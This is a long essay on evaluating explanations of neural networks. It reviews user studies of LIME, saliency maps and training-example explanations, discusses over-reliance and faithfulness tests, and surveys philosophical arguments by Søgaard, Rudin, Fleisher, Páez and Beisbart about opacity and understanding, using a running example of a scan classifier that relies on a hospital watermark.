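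When two methods conflict, they may be explaining different things, as Grad-CAM and the maps of training images did. If their explanations are incompatible, an intervention can test them, provided they imply different results. Suppose a saliency map highlights a dark patch in the scan, but the influential training scans suggest the watermark matters. Erasing each separately shows which the output depends on. Interventions can also seem to conflict. Erasing the watermark from the scan may change the label even though retraining without hospital A's scans does not. Both results can be correct if the network also learned the association from other hospitals' scans. The next step is then to retrain with the watermark erased from every training scan.

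## Testing whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can hold up under all these interventions and still be useless to the radiologist who has to act on it. Only an experiment with people can show whether it helps. Researchers have mostly used four tasks. In forward simulation, participants predict the network's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the network's output after the input is edited. In error spotting, they look for wrong outputs or mislabelled data. In joint decisions, they make the diagnosis themselves with the network's advice.

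The two simulation tasks measure simulatability, which is how well a person with an explanation can predict the network's output. Joint decisions measure how well a person with an explanation does the task itself. An explanation may help a radiologist diagnose better by pointing her to a patch she had overlooked, without helping her predict the network's next output.

### Choosing the controls

A participant can do well in a simulation test without learning anything from the explanation. LIME's output, for example, includes a predicted score, so participants tested on the same inputs they saw explained could read the answers from the explanations. Participants can also give the true label as their prediction of the network's output. If the network is right on 90 per cent of scans, a radiologist who always correctly identifies whether a scan shows a tumour will predict 90 per cent of the network's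 outputs without knowing anything about the network. Choosing test scans so that the network is wrong on half of them reduces the radiologist's score to 50 per cent.

People also learn from examples alone, so the control group should see the same inputs and outputs for the same amount of time, but without the explanations.

A study of joint decisions by people and a network needs two comparison groups, one that works without the network and one that sees its outputs but no explanations. Suppose doctors diagnose 70 per cent of scans correctly on their own, 81 per cent with the network's labels, and 82 per cent with labels and explanations. Without the labels-only group, researchers could attribute the whole 12-point gain to the explanations, which added only one point. If the network alone gets 85 per cent right, the doctors would have been more accurate if they had accepted every label.

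### Hase and Bansal's simulation tests

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) was the first study to combine unseen test cases, balanced data and a baseline in which people saw examples without explanations. It collected more than 2,100 predictions of two networks' outputs from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

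Besides LIME and Anchors, the study tested three methods of its own. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits to the input that flips the output. Prototype shows a similar case and the features that make it similar, but it needs a network with a special final layer. Composite combines the other four methods.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their outputs and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Before seeing explanations, they predicted correctly about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on income. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with its 95 per cent confidence interval. The last two columns regroup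 the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

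Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero: LIME on income and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one in 20 intervals would exclude zero by chance. But the intervals are wide enough that most of the methods could have helped by five points or more. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, which isn't quite justified, because participants also saw the material a second time. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much seeing the material again improved results.

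A correct explanation may not help people predict a network's output. In one such failure, the network classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", among other changes, and the label became negative. Because the anchor was no longer in the review, it didn't help participants predict the new label. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

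Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both datasets, yet Composite had no clear effect on accuracy. For the reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings and accuracy may therefore be weakly related, but asking users whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them.

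### Editing inputs and finding errors

A harder test is to have people change the model's output themselves. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to edit hotel reviews so that models that distinguish genuine from fake reviews became less confident in their original label. Participants saw explanations only while learning about the model.

With a linear model that looks only at which words occur, participants who had seen the words' coefficients did better than the control group. With BERT, participants who saw popular local explanations did no better than those who saw none. A list of word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT on the whole task did help, probably because these weights applied to every review, while each local explanation covered only one review and inputs close to it.

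Simple models are also easier for people to predict. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 1,250 laypeople. Participants estimated a linear model's output better when they could see its weights and it had two features instead of eight. As the paper points out, making this estimate only takes multiplication, so the result may not carry over to a neural network.

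There is little evidence on whether explanations help people spot errors. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested explanations on a task with mislabelled data and found no evidence that they improved accuracy, though its sample was too small to detect a slight improvement. Even when explanations followed simple rules, participants gave different accounts of them.

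### Joint decisions

Many more studies have tested explanations as decision aids. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people without any AI, but only slightly better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference.

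In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to carry out a meta-analysis of generative AI, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

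The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result isn't directly comparable with Haag's seemingly less favorable one, because the baseline is a person without any AI, so the gain includes the benefit of the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that studies with a given feature may differ from the rest in other ways. An "explanation" from generative AI may be text that the model writes about its own answer, which is very different from a set of Shapley values.

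Explanations can help on some tasks even when their average benefit is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's behavioural value as people's average accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and applies this measure to two earlier experiments. In one, all three types of explanation reliably helped participants recognise deceptive texts. The paper also estimates how much people could gain by using the explanations ideally. Most of the potential gain lay in helping them use information in the text itself, which could raise accuracy by roughly 10 per cent in one experiment and 15 per cent in the other, compared with having only the AI's prediction.

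### Confidence without accuracy

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people rely on a network sensibly. Suppose a network sorts 100 scans into "tumour" and "healthy" and gets 80 right. Two groups of doctors see its labels, one with explanations and one without:

| Group | Followed the 80 right labels | Followed the 20 wrong labels | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70 | 10 | 80 |
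| Labels and explanations | 76 | 16 | 80 |

The explanations led doctors to agree with the network on 92 scans instead of 80, but did not increase the number of correct decisions. Doctors rejected fewer correct labels but also caught fewer errors. This is over-reliance, and researchers who measured only agreement or trust would have counted it as a success. To detect it, researchers have to include cases where the network is wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

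*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a similar finding by Bussone and colleagues, who studied primary care physicians diagnosing balance disorders. Physicians who got detailed explanations relied too heavily on the system and accepted its results even though they knew it could be wrong.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. Whether higher trust is good depends on whether the system deserves it, and the correlation can't show that.

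### Showing people training examples

Most of this research concerns explanations of the input. User tests of training examples are rarer, and they usually use examples chosen by similarity rather than influence. According to *EUCA* (2021), Cai and colleagues showed similar examples to some of the 1,150 laypeople in a study on an online drawing and guessing platform. Those users felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable, but neither result shows that they could predict what it would do.

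Studies that directly compare example-based explanations with feature attributions don't consistently favour either. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists one in which feature-based explanations improved joint performance and examples had no significant effect. In another, examples helped experts and feature-based explanations helped novices.

These results may not apply to influence functions, which often rank outliers highest. *RelatIF* (2020) proposes a relative influence score that selects more intuitive examples, but leaves a user study to future research. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) still called for research that starts from users.

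People may also misread an influential example. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that they can take it either as a similar case or as a counterfactual, in which the loss on this input would have been different without that example in the training data. A radiologist who mistakes a harmful training scan for a similar case would draw the wrong conclusion, so a user test should tell participants what the ranking means and check that they understood.

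Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, came closer to testing both kinds of evidence together. They showed 163 people photographs that a network had misclassified, each next to a similar training image. For half of the photographs, boxes also marked an important region and the matching region in the training image. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct.

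The main result was a difference between average ratings of 1.93 and 1.77, but both averages come from explanations with boxes, on two different sets of photographs, so comparing them reveals little about the boxes' effect. A later analysis covered ambiguous photographs in one of the sets, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". Ratings averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without (one-sided p = 0.036). Kenny and colleagues see this as better calibration, because the box shows that the network relied on the lemons. But the labels were all wrong according to the dataset, so the boxes may instead have made people more willing to accept an error. No participants judged the photographs without an explanation or had to predict the network's outputs.

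We found no study that tests influence scores and feature attributions together on users, although one may exist. Such a study would need four groups, who see influence scores, feature attributions, both or neither. Hase and Bansal's Composite method, which showed users a similar case alongside LIME's weights, gives reason not to assume that two explanations help more than one.

### Explanations that are easy but untrue

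A false explanation can score well on a prediction test if it is simple and happens to fit the test cases. Imagine a network that outputs "tumour" exactly when a scan has a hospital's watermark. Of 100 test scans, 50 have the watermark. A dark patch appears on 45 of those and on 5 of the others. An explanation that attributes the output to dark patches is false, but participants who follow it will predict 90 of the 100 outputs correctly. An accurate map that spreads small scores over 300 regions of the image might leave them unable to predict the outputs.

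Counterfactual simulation can catch this if the edits separate the two features. If the researcher erases all the watermarks, the network outputs "healthy" every time, and participants who look for dark patches predict its output incorrectly on half of the scans. But the researcher has to think of that edit, so the usual reply to the objection is to pair user tests with faithfulness tests, which don't depend on what people find easy.

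Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, study one such test. It ranks the features by an explanation's scores and compares the network's accuracy with only the top-ranked features to its accuracy with only the rest:

$$\text{EPC}(k) = \frac{k}{100} \times \frac{P_{\text{top}} - P_{\text{rest}}}{P_{\text{all}}}$$

$k$ is the share of features in the lower-ranked part, and each $P$ is the accuracy with the features named. If accuracy is 0.90 with all features, 0.81 with the top 30 per cent and 0.36 with the other 70 per cent, the coefficient is 0.7 × 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.35. Perfect separation would normally give 0.7. The overall score compares the coefficient with its value under perfect separation across all values of $k$.

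Despite the title, the validation had no participants, so it did not show whether anyone could use the explanations. It compared them with a list of words people scored for sentiment and with boxes people drew around objects in photographs. On film reviews, Integrated Gradients had both the highest faithfulness score (0.92) and the highest correlation with the word list (0.65). This shows that the explanations resembled what people would expect.

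Some of the paper's examples show how misleading that resemblance can be. In a photograph of a building at sunset, both Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM placed about 90 per cent of their top pixels inside the human-drawn box. When the network saw only those pixels, its confidence was 0.86 for Integrated Gradients and 0.04 for Grad-CAM, which had highlighted the orange sky within the box. For a picture of a parachutist, Grad-CAM highlighted only blue sky outside the box. A person would probably reject that explanation, yet the network predicted the correct label from those pixels alone with a confidence of 0.96.

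In the watermark example, the dark-patch explanation would fail a faithfulness test, because covering the patch leaves the output unchanged. The map of 300 regions might pass that test but fail a test with users. Grouping its regions into recognisable parts, including the watermark, could make the map usable, but both tests would have to be repeated on the new version.

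## Deciding whether an explanation amounts to understanding

Suppose an explanation matches what the network does and helps radiologists predict its outputs. Do they understand why the network labelled a scan "tumour"? Some philosophers would require a true account of what happened inside the network. Others accept a simplified account that is strictly speaking false, as long as people can use it.

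### Understanding the network or understanding tumours

A radiologist may want to understand the network itself or use it to learn about tumours. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, explains the difference with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coins lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model is easy to understand, but it explains segregation in real cities only if there is evidence that residents move for this reason. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". She considers it the main obstacle to understanding the world with a neural network, and thinks the network's opacity matters much less.

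An explanation of the scan network's output has to show whether the network responds to dark patches. Whether dark patches are a sign of cancer is a different question, about the link between the patches and the disease. The two questions aren't fully separate, because an investigator who discovers that the network relies on a hospital's watermark learns both how the network works and that it is a poor guide to cancer.

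A network can also be opaque at several levels. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes transparency about the algorithm (functional), the code that implements it (structural), and what happened when a particular machine ran that code (run). A perfect account of the algorithm wouldn't reveal that a programming error turned the scan upside down or that a faulty memory chip changed a number. Most of the philosophical debate is about the algorithm.

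### Søgaard's test for sources of opacity

Søgaard, who separated inference-opacity from training-opacity, also asks what causes them. He considers five properties that people blame: networks are large, they compute with continuous values, they are nonlinear, their parameters have no predefined meaning, and they learn from small batches of data in a particular order. To find out which property is enough to cause opacity, he adds one to a transparent model, either a small decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions) or a small Naive Bayes classifier (which combines probabilities counted directly from the data). Removing a property from a network would be a worse test, because a network with two sources of opacity would still be opaque after losing one.

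Three of the five properties fail the test. Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities and decision trees are nonlinear, yet small versions of both are easy to follow. Søgaard also gives a chain of two nonlinear steps. The first turns $x$ into $3x + 4$ if $x$ is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the result is above 15, the second multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. A patient reader can work out that the chain returns $x$ up to 15, $4x + 3$ from there to 30, and $12x + 19$ above that. As for parameters without a predefined meaning, a hidden neuron that combines two inputs is no harder to understand than mass, which combines volume and density.

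Søgaard argues that size causes inference-opacity. He uses film reviews to answer the objection that a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is still transparent because one can go through them one by one. In a short review, a person can see that four positive words outweigh two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the number of relevant words exceeds what anyone can keep in mind, and there may be no adequate shorter list. But size doesn't cause training-opacity, because each probability in a huge Naive Bayes classifier is still a simple count.

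The argument about size is convincing up to a point, but it treats two different situations alike. In a large Naive Bayes classifier, one can still say exactly how much each word contributed and what would happen without it. In a network, the effect of a word may depend on all the others. With 30 yes-or-no features, a model that adds up separate effects needs 31 numbers, while a model with arbitrary interactions may need more than a billion. The philosopher John Zerilli makes a similar distinction between models that people can inspect piece by piece and models that they can take in all at once. Søgaard rejects this distinction because Zerilli ties it to linearity, and some nonlinear trees are easy to understand. Those trees show that nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model opaque, but they don't show that it makes no difference in a large model. A test that adds one property at a time to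 a small model can't detect an effect that requires both size and nonlinearity.

Søgaard anticipates the worry about combinations and answers that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. But the following rule may be one. Take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, replace it with $4x(1 - x)$, repeat this 50 times, and output "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The rule fits on one line, but a tiny difference between two inputs roughly doubles with each step, so inputs that differ by a millionth usually produce unrelated values after about 20 steps. Nobody can say on inspection why one input gets "yes" and the other "no". Søgaard could reply that 50 steps make the model large, as he does for long chains of nonlinear functions. But then "size" has to include the length of the computation, and a model with fewer parameters isn't necessarily easier to understand.

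### Whether the order of training matters

A model with one weight illustrates Søgaard's claim that networks are training-opaque because their weights depend on the order of small updates. The weight starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway towards the value of a training example. If the examples are 1 and then 3, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. In the reverse order, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. After millions of updates, nobody can work out from the finished weights what effect each example had. Søgaard makes an exception for algorithms that learn in steps but are guaranteed to produce the same model whatever the order of the examples, such as one method for growing decision trees.

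This has no bearing on inference-opacity. Randomly chosen starting values could happen to produce exactly the same network without any training, and it would be just as hard to understand.

However, order can't be the only source of training-opacity. A network with a million parameters could start from recorded values and use the whole training set at every step. The examples would then have no order, but experts still couldn't say on inspection how a particular parameter's value came from the data, because every step depends on all the steps before it. Training without batches therefore wouldn't make large networks training-transparent, although this doesn't refute the claim that order-sensitivity is sufficient for training-opacity.

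The claim of sufficiency also depends on having no record of the training order. If someone wrote down that the order was 1 and then 3, the final weight of 1.75 is easy to explain. The first example contributed 0.25, because the second update halved its effect, and the second contributed 1.5. Søgaard accepts this, and says that a network's training is inaccessible only without its history. For real networks, the problem is the length of that history. He estimates that for $m$ batches and $n$ parameters, one would have to summarise at least $m \times n^2$ interactions, which is $10^{18}$ if both numbers are a million. Predicting the finished parameters from a few dozen characteristics of the dataset would give a much shorter explanation, but it would leave out the path that training took.

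Distributional attribution removes the dependence on order by averaging over many training runs, so it no longer explains one particular network. In the example, the average weight over both orders is 1.5, and the 3 contributes 1.125 of it, but in the run that actually happened, the 3 contributed 1.5. Explaining how one particular network came to call a scan a tumour would require the history of its training run, or at least an estimate that follows it closely.

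### Short summaries and faithful ones

If a network is opaque because it is large, people need a smaller description of it. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. Shrinking the network isn't enough, because removing 95% of a million parameters still leaves 50,000. He proposes choosing the description that minimises a weighted sum of its size and its disagreement with the network. LIME's objective has the same form.

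The choice of weights can change which description is best. Suppose three descriptions of the scan network mention 1, 5 and 50 patches and disagree with it on 20, 8 and 3 per cent of altered scans. If the penalty for each patch equals the penalty for one percentage point of disagreement, the totals are 21, 13 and 53, so the description with five patches is best. If the penalty for each patch is only a tenth as large, the totals are 20.1, 8.5 and 8, and the one with 50 patches is best. The right penalty depends on who has to read the description and how much harm an error would do, not on anything about the network.

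But a short description isn't always less faithful. The imaginary network that responds only to the watermark could have a billion parameters, and one sentence would still describe all its outputs without error. Nobody could find that sentence by reading so many parameters, but a network's size doesn't rule out a short, accurate description.

### Opaque compared with a doctor

Søgaard thinks that opacity matters in practice only if there is a more transparent alternative, and that doctors are opaque too. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, and Eric suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary can't settle this, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. There is also no record of all the patients she has seen and in what order, but a developer can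 record a network's computations and its training history. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice.

He is right that investigators have better access to a network, but his own argument about size implies that access isn't enough. Being able to experiment on a network is more useful. An investigator can submit Eric's photograph a thousand times with different eyebrows, and the earlier attempts won't affect the later ones, whereas Mary would realise by the second photograph that she was being tested. However, a colleague can ask Mary whether she considered other diagnoses, and she can recognise her mistake and change her mind.

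The comparison also leaves out a third option, which is for the hospital to use a model simple enough to read.

### Rudin's objection and Fleisher's reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends this third option for high-stakes decisions. In a passage quoted in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, she argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation reproduced everything the original model computes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Any useful separate explanation therefore gets something wrong, and the person relying on it doesn't know where. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, avoids this problem because people can read the model itself.

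Rudin's argument works well against surrogate models, which are meant to stand in for the network, but less well against more modest explanations. The statement "Without the watermark, the network would have labelled this scan 'healthy'" may be completely true without reproducing the network. Rudin could reply that it covers only one change to one scan, and the patient can't tell what else would have changed the label. With a decision tree of five questions, the patient can see everything that would have changed it. This advantage disappears if the tree needs thousands of questions, as Søgaard's argument about size implies.

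Other critics go further than Rudin and say that such explanations give people only a false impression of understanding. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection. The critics argue that a surrogate computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives a different output, so it probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts both premises but rejects the inference, because scientific models have the same two faults and still provide understanding.

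One of his examples is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The law assumes that molecules take up almost no space and never attract each other. Physicists know that this is false and have a more accurate equation, but students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Another example is a model of vampire bats, which feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. The model explains how such sharing could evolve, although it assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually.

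Fleisher finds three benefits in these deliberate falsehoods. They make the model simple enough to follow, they show which factors make no difference, and they remove real but distracting factors so that one pattern stands out. He argues that LIME has all three benefits. Its weighted sum is simple, greying out a region shows that it hardly matters, and looking only at inputs near the original leaves out large changes that the user doesn't care about.

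Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, and they know that treating the attraction between molecules as zero is a simplification. LIME's users often don't know when its explanation fails or which of its zeros are simplifications, which weakens the comparison. A patch may have a coefficient of zero because it doesn't matter or because the software was set to keep only five patches, and the picture looks the same in both cases. The sign of a coefficient can even depend on how LIME weights the altered inputs, as earlier examples showed.

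Fleisher responds that people should judge surrogates as they judge other scientific models, by whether they fit the evidence and predict well. He concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree and that successful uses may be rare now, and claims only that nothing rules out such uses in principle. His reply is sound, and it makes the dispute depend largely on tests such as checking a surrogate's fit on fresh queries. It also means that a comparison to the ideal gas law is not enough to defend an individual LIME explanation.

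Fleisher himself gives Rudin's position some support, because he distinguishes explaining how a decision came about from giving the person affected the reasons they are owed. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of a low income, he says, the low income must actually have driven the decision. An approximation that is good enough for an engineer looking for faults may therefore not be good enough for the applicant. Fleisher agrees that interpretable models should replace networks in such cases if they are equally accurate, but notes that many developers think networks have a clear advantage in tasks such as image recognition and translation.

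### Understanding as successful use

Páez agrees with the critics that surrogates are false, and he thinks that scientific explanations have to be true. He therefore proposes to stop calling surrogates explanations and to ask whether they produce understanding. He takes understanding to be an ability. People who understand a system can say what would happen if something were different, and they can repair it, improve it, profit from it or even trick it. What counts as understanding also depends on context. In the seventeenth century, scientists found forces intelligible only if they acted by contact, but after Newton's success they accepted that gravity acts at a distance.

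This standard is attractive partly because anyone can test it by watching what people do. It also leads Páez to prefer surrogates of the whole network, such as decision trees and lists of rules, to explanations of single outputs. From a counterfactual explanation, an applicant can learn how to change the result but not why the change works. A rule connects the features to each other and applies to many cases.

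The evidence he gives for this preference is mixed. In one experiment he describes, by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped participants identify the factor behind a system's advice but didn't help them predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals helped with neither. Rules therefore did better, but only at identifying the factor, and predicting the advice seems closer to his own idea of understanding. He also cites a list of if-then rules that predicted strokes about as accurately as more complex models. That list was designed to make predictions itself rather than to imitate a network, so it supports Rudin's advice at least as much as his.

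A deeper problem is that false beliefs can be useful. In the earlier example, people correctly predicted most of the scan network's outputs from dark patches. Their explanation was false, though, and it seems wrong to say that they understood the network.

A defender of Páez can answer that the test was too narrow, because understanding also requires correct predictions for scans with the watermark erased. This is a good answer, but it brings the standard closer to requiring that the explanation be true. The more kinds of change people have to predict correctly, the fewer false explanations will pass. Páez says that a surrogate only has to be "true enough" for its users' purposes. The example shows why "enough" has to cover situations in which one of two features that usually occur together appears without the other.

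### Whether only the internal process answers "why"

Two networks can give the same outputs in different ways. One might add $a$ and $b$ and then double the sum, while the other doubles each number and adds the results. No one can tell them apart by querying them. But if someone sets the first hidden neuron to zero, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs $2b$. People who favour mechanistic explanation conclude that fully explaining why a network produced its output requires an account of the process inside it as well as its inputs and outputs.

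Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defended the possibility of such explanations in 2021, and Páez wrote his chapter largely in response. They argue that complexity never makes something impossible to explain. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a long list of laws that together imply that law, and the longer argument is still an explanation even if it is harder to understand. For a neural network, an explanation could list the weights, the connections and the input values, and derive the output from them. It could also describe the network as a mechanism whose neurons receive signals and pass them on.

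Páez objects that talk of causes and mechanisms is an analogy, because artificial neurons are steps in a calculation and pass on only numbers. In the physical theories of causation that these authors borrow, a cause passes on something such as energy or momentum. He accepts that the electronics carrying out the calculation are a physical process, but says nobody can match their activity to the network's operations, and another run may use different circuits. He also argues that one can't verify which parameters a network uses, because many settings would produce equally accurate models.

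The last objection fails for anyone who has the network. Many settings may fit the training data equally well, but an engineer can read this network's settings from its saved parameters. The objection about causation depends on what counts as a cause. Fleisher adopts an account on which one thing causes another if changing the first changes the second while everything else that could explain the result stays fixed. On that account, overwriting a neuron's value and watching the output is an ordinary causal experiment, whether or not the neuron has any energy to pass on. Páez himself says that an account like this would suit networks better.

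The best objection to the mechanistic standard is Søgaard's, that a derivation listing a billion weights may explain the output in some abstract sense but doesn't help anyone understand it. Erasmus and his colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that the derivation is an explanation, not that it is a good one. Understanding requires a coarser description of the mechanism, such as "This attention head continues patterns from earlier in the text", which leaves out what the head does on unusual inputs and what other heads contribute. Like a LIME explanation, a readable mechanistic explanation is therefore an idealisation. Unlike a LIME explanation, it has to predict what happens when someone changes the network's insides.

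### Beisbart's five conditions

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart sets a more demanding standard, combining several philosophical theories of explanatory understanding into five conditions. To understand why something happened, a person must have an explanation that contains no irrelevant detail and is correct at least in its main points. The person must also accept the explanation, have good grounds for accepting it, and be able to use it to draw conclusions. The necessary abilities include putting the explanation into one's own words and working out what would follow if the facts were slightly different.

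Beisbart applies these conditions to scientists who use networks to understand the world. A network may forecast a thunderstorm correctly, but the scientists who trained it usually don't know whether its calculations reflect laws or causes, so they have no explanation of the storm to accept, justify or reason with. In one apparent exception, researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of planets. Beisbart describes this case as "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers had built Newton's second and third laws into the network.

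The same conditions can be used to test explanations of the network itself, and the condition about abilities is the most revealing. Someone who has watched a network label thousands of scans may be able to guess its next label without knowing why. Beisbart would say that this person grasps some connections but lacks explanatory understanding, because the guesses don't come from an explanation. A radiologist who can answer "what if" questions only by running the network again also lacks this understanding, since Beisbart argues that in such cases at most the person and the computer together understand.

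One can object that this is too strict, because physicists also use computers to draw conclusions from their theories, and nobody denies that they understand those theories. The likely reply is that physicists know the equations and leave only the arithmetic to the computer, whereas the radiologist doesn't know the corresponding rule. This reply seems right about the radiologist, but some cases will be borderline, such as an engineer who knows the main rule and queries the network only about exceptions.

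It is also debatable whether understanding requires good grounds for believing the explanation. Beisbart notes that the list of abilities he takes from the philosopher Alison Hills doesn't include this condition. A student who guesses the right explanation and can reason with it perfectly may well understand the output. But a hospital deciding whether to trust the explanation also needs good grounds for believing it.

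### One explanation under every standard

Suppose an investigation of the scan network ends with this explanation: the network labelled the scan "tumour" rather than "healthy" because of hospital A's watermark, and it learned to do so because most training scans from hospital A showed tumours. The evidence is as follows:

- Erasing the watermark changes the label of this scan, and of 92 out of 100 others that have it.
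- A LIME surrogate with five patches ranks the watermark first and has an $R^2$ of 0.8 on fresh queries.
- Scans from hospital A have the highest influence scores. In five new training runs with all watermarks erased, the network labels the scan "healthy" every time.
- Radiologists who have read the explanation correctly predict the labels of 85 per cent of edited scans, compared with 60 per cent in a control group.

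Nobody has looked for the part of the network that detects the watermark, and the developer didn't record the order of the training data.

| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A short, faithful account of the output (Søgaard) | Mostly passes | One sentence covers this scan and 92 of the 100 others, but not the other eight |
| An account of how the parameters arose (Søgaard) | Fails | The new runs show what the data tend to teach, not what happened in the original run |
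| A model that people can read (Rudin) | Fails | The network that labels patients' scans is as unreadable as before |
| A useful idealisation (Fleisher) | Passes near this scan | The surrogate is simple and its fit is known, but only for similar scans |
| Successful use (Páez) | Mostly passes | Radiologists can predict the effects of edits, and engineers know how to remove the fault |
| The internal process (mechanistic explanation) | Fails | The evidence doesn't identify any component |
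| The five conditions (Beisbart) | Depends on the person | The investigators meet them fairly well, but a patient who has only heard the result may not |

The last row is easy to overlook, but whether an explanation provides understanding depends partly on the reader. The investigators know the evidence and can reason from the watermark to other scans. A patient who is told "it was the watermark" has the same correct explanation, but may not be able to say what would happen to a scan with half a watermark, and has no reason to believe the explanation beyond trust in the investigators.

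If engineers found a few neurons that respond to the watermark, and silencing them changed the label while silencing others didn't, the explanation would come closer to meeting the mechanistic standard. The explanation might also account for the eight exceptions. But no amount of such work would satisfy Rudin, because the hospital would still be using a model that people can't read.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

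One can sort these disputes by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they knew the result of every relevant experiment. Rudin and the developers who prefer networks would probably disagree less, because much of their dispute is about whether a readable model can label scans as accurately as a network. The same is probably true of people who disagree about whether a particular surrogate fits the network or whether radiologists can use it.

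Fleisher and Páez wouldn't change their positions, because they hardly disagree about the facts. Both think that a false model can help people understand a network, and both rely on the philosophers of science Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, but only Fleisher calls the result an explanation. The dispute about whether artificial neurons have causes and effects is also mostly about words, since both sides can agree on what happens when someone overwrites a neuron.

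Whether an explanation must describe the internal process is partly a factual question. Two networks that agree on every scan tested so far may differ on unfamiliar scans or after further training, and knowing how they work internally might help predict those differences. If it does, engineers have a practical reason to want a mechanistic explanation, whatever "understanding" means. If two networks agreed on every possible input, as the two that double and add numbers do, someone could still insist that only the internal process explains why each gives its output, but for a person who cares only about outputs, that would be a disagreement about the word "why".

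Other disagreements remain even when people agree on the facts and on what the words mean. Everyone might accept that the watermark explanation fails for eight scans in 100 and still disagree about whether a cancer clinic should rely on it. The answer depends on how much a wrong explanation would harm the patient and what the alternatives are.
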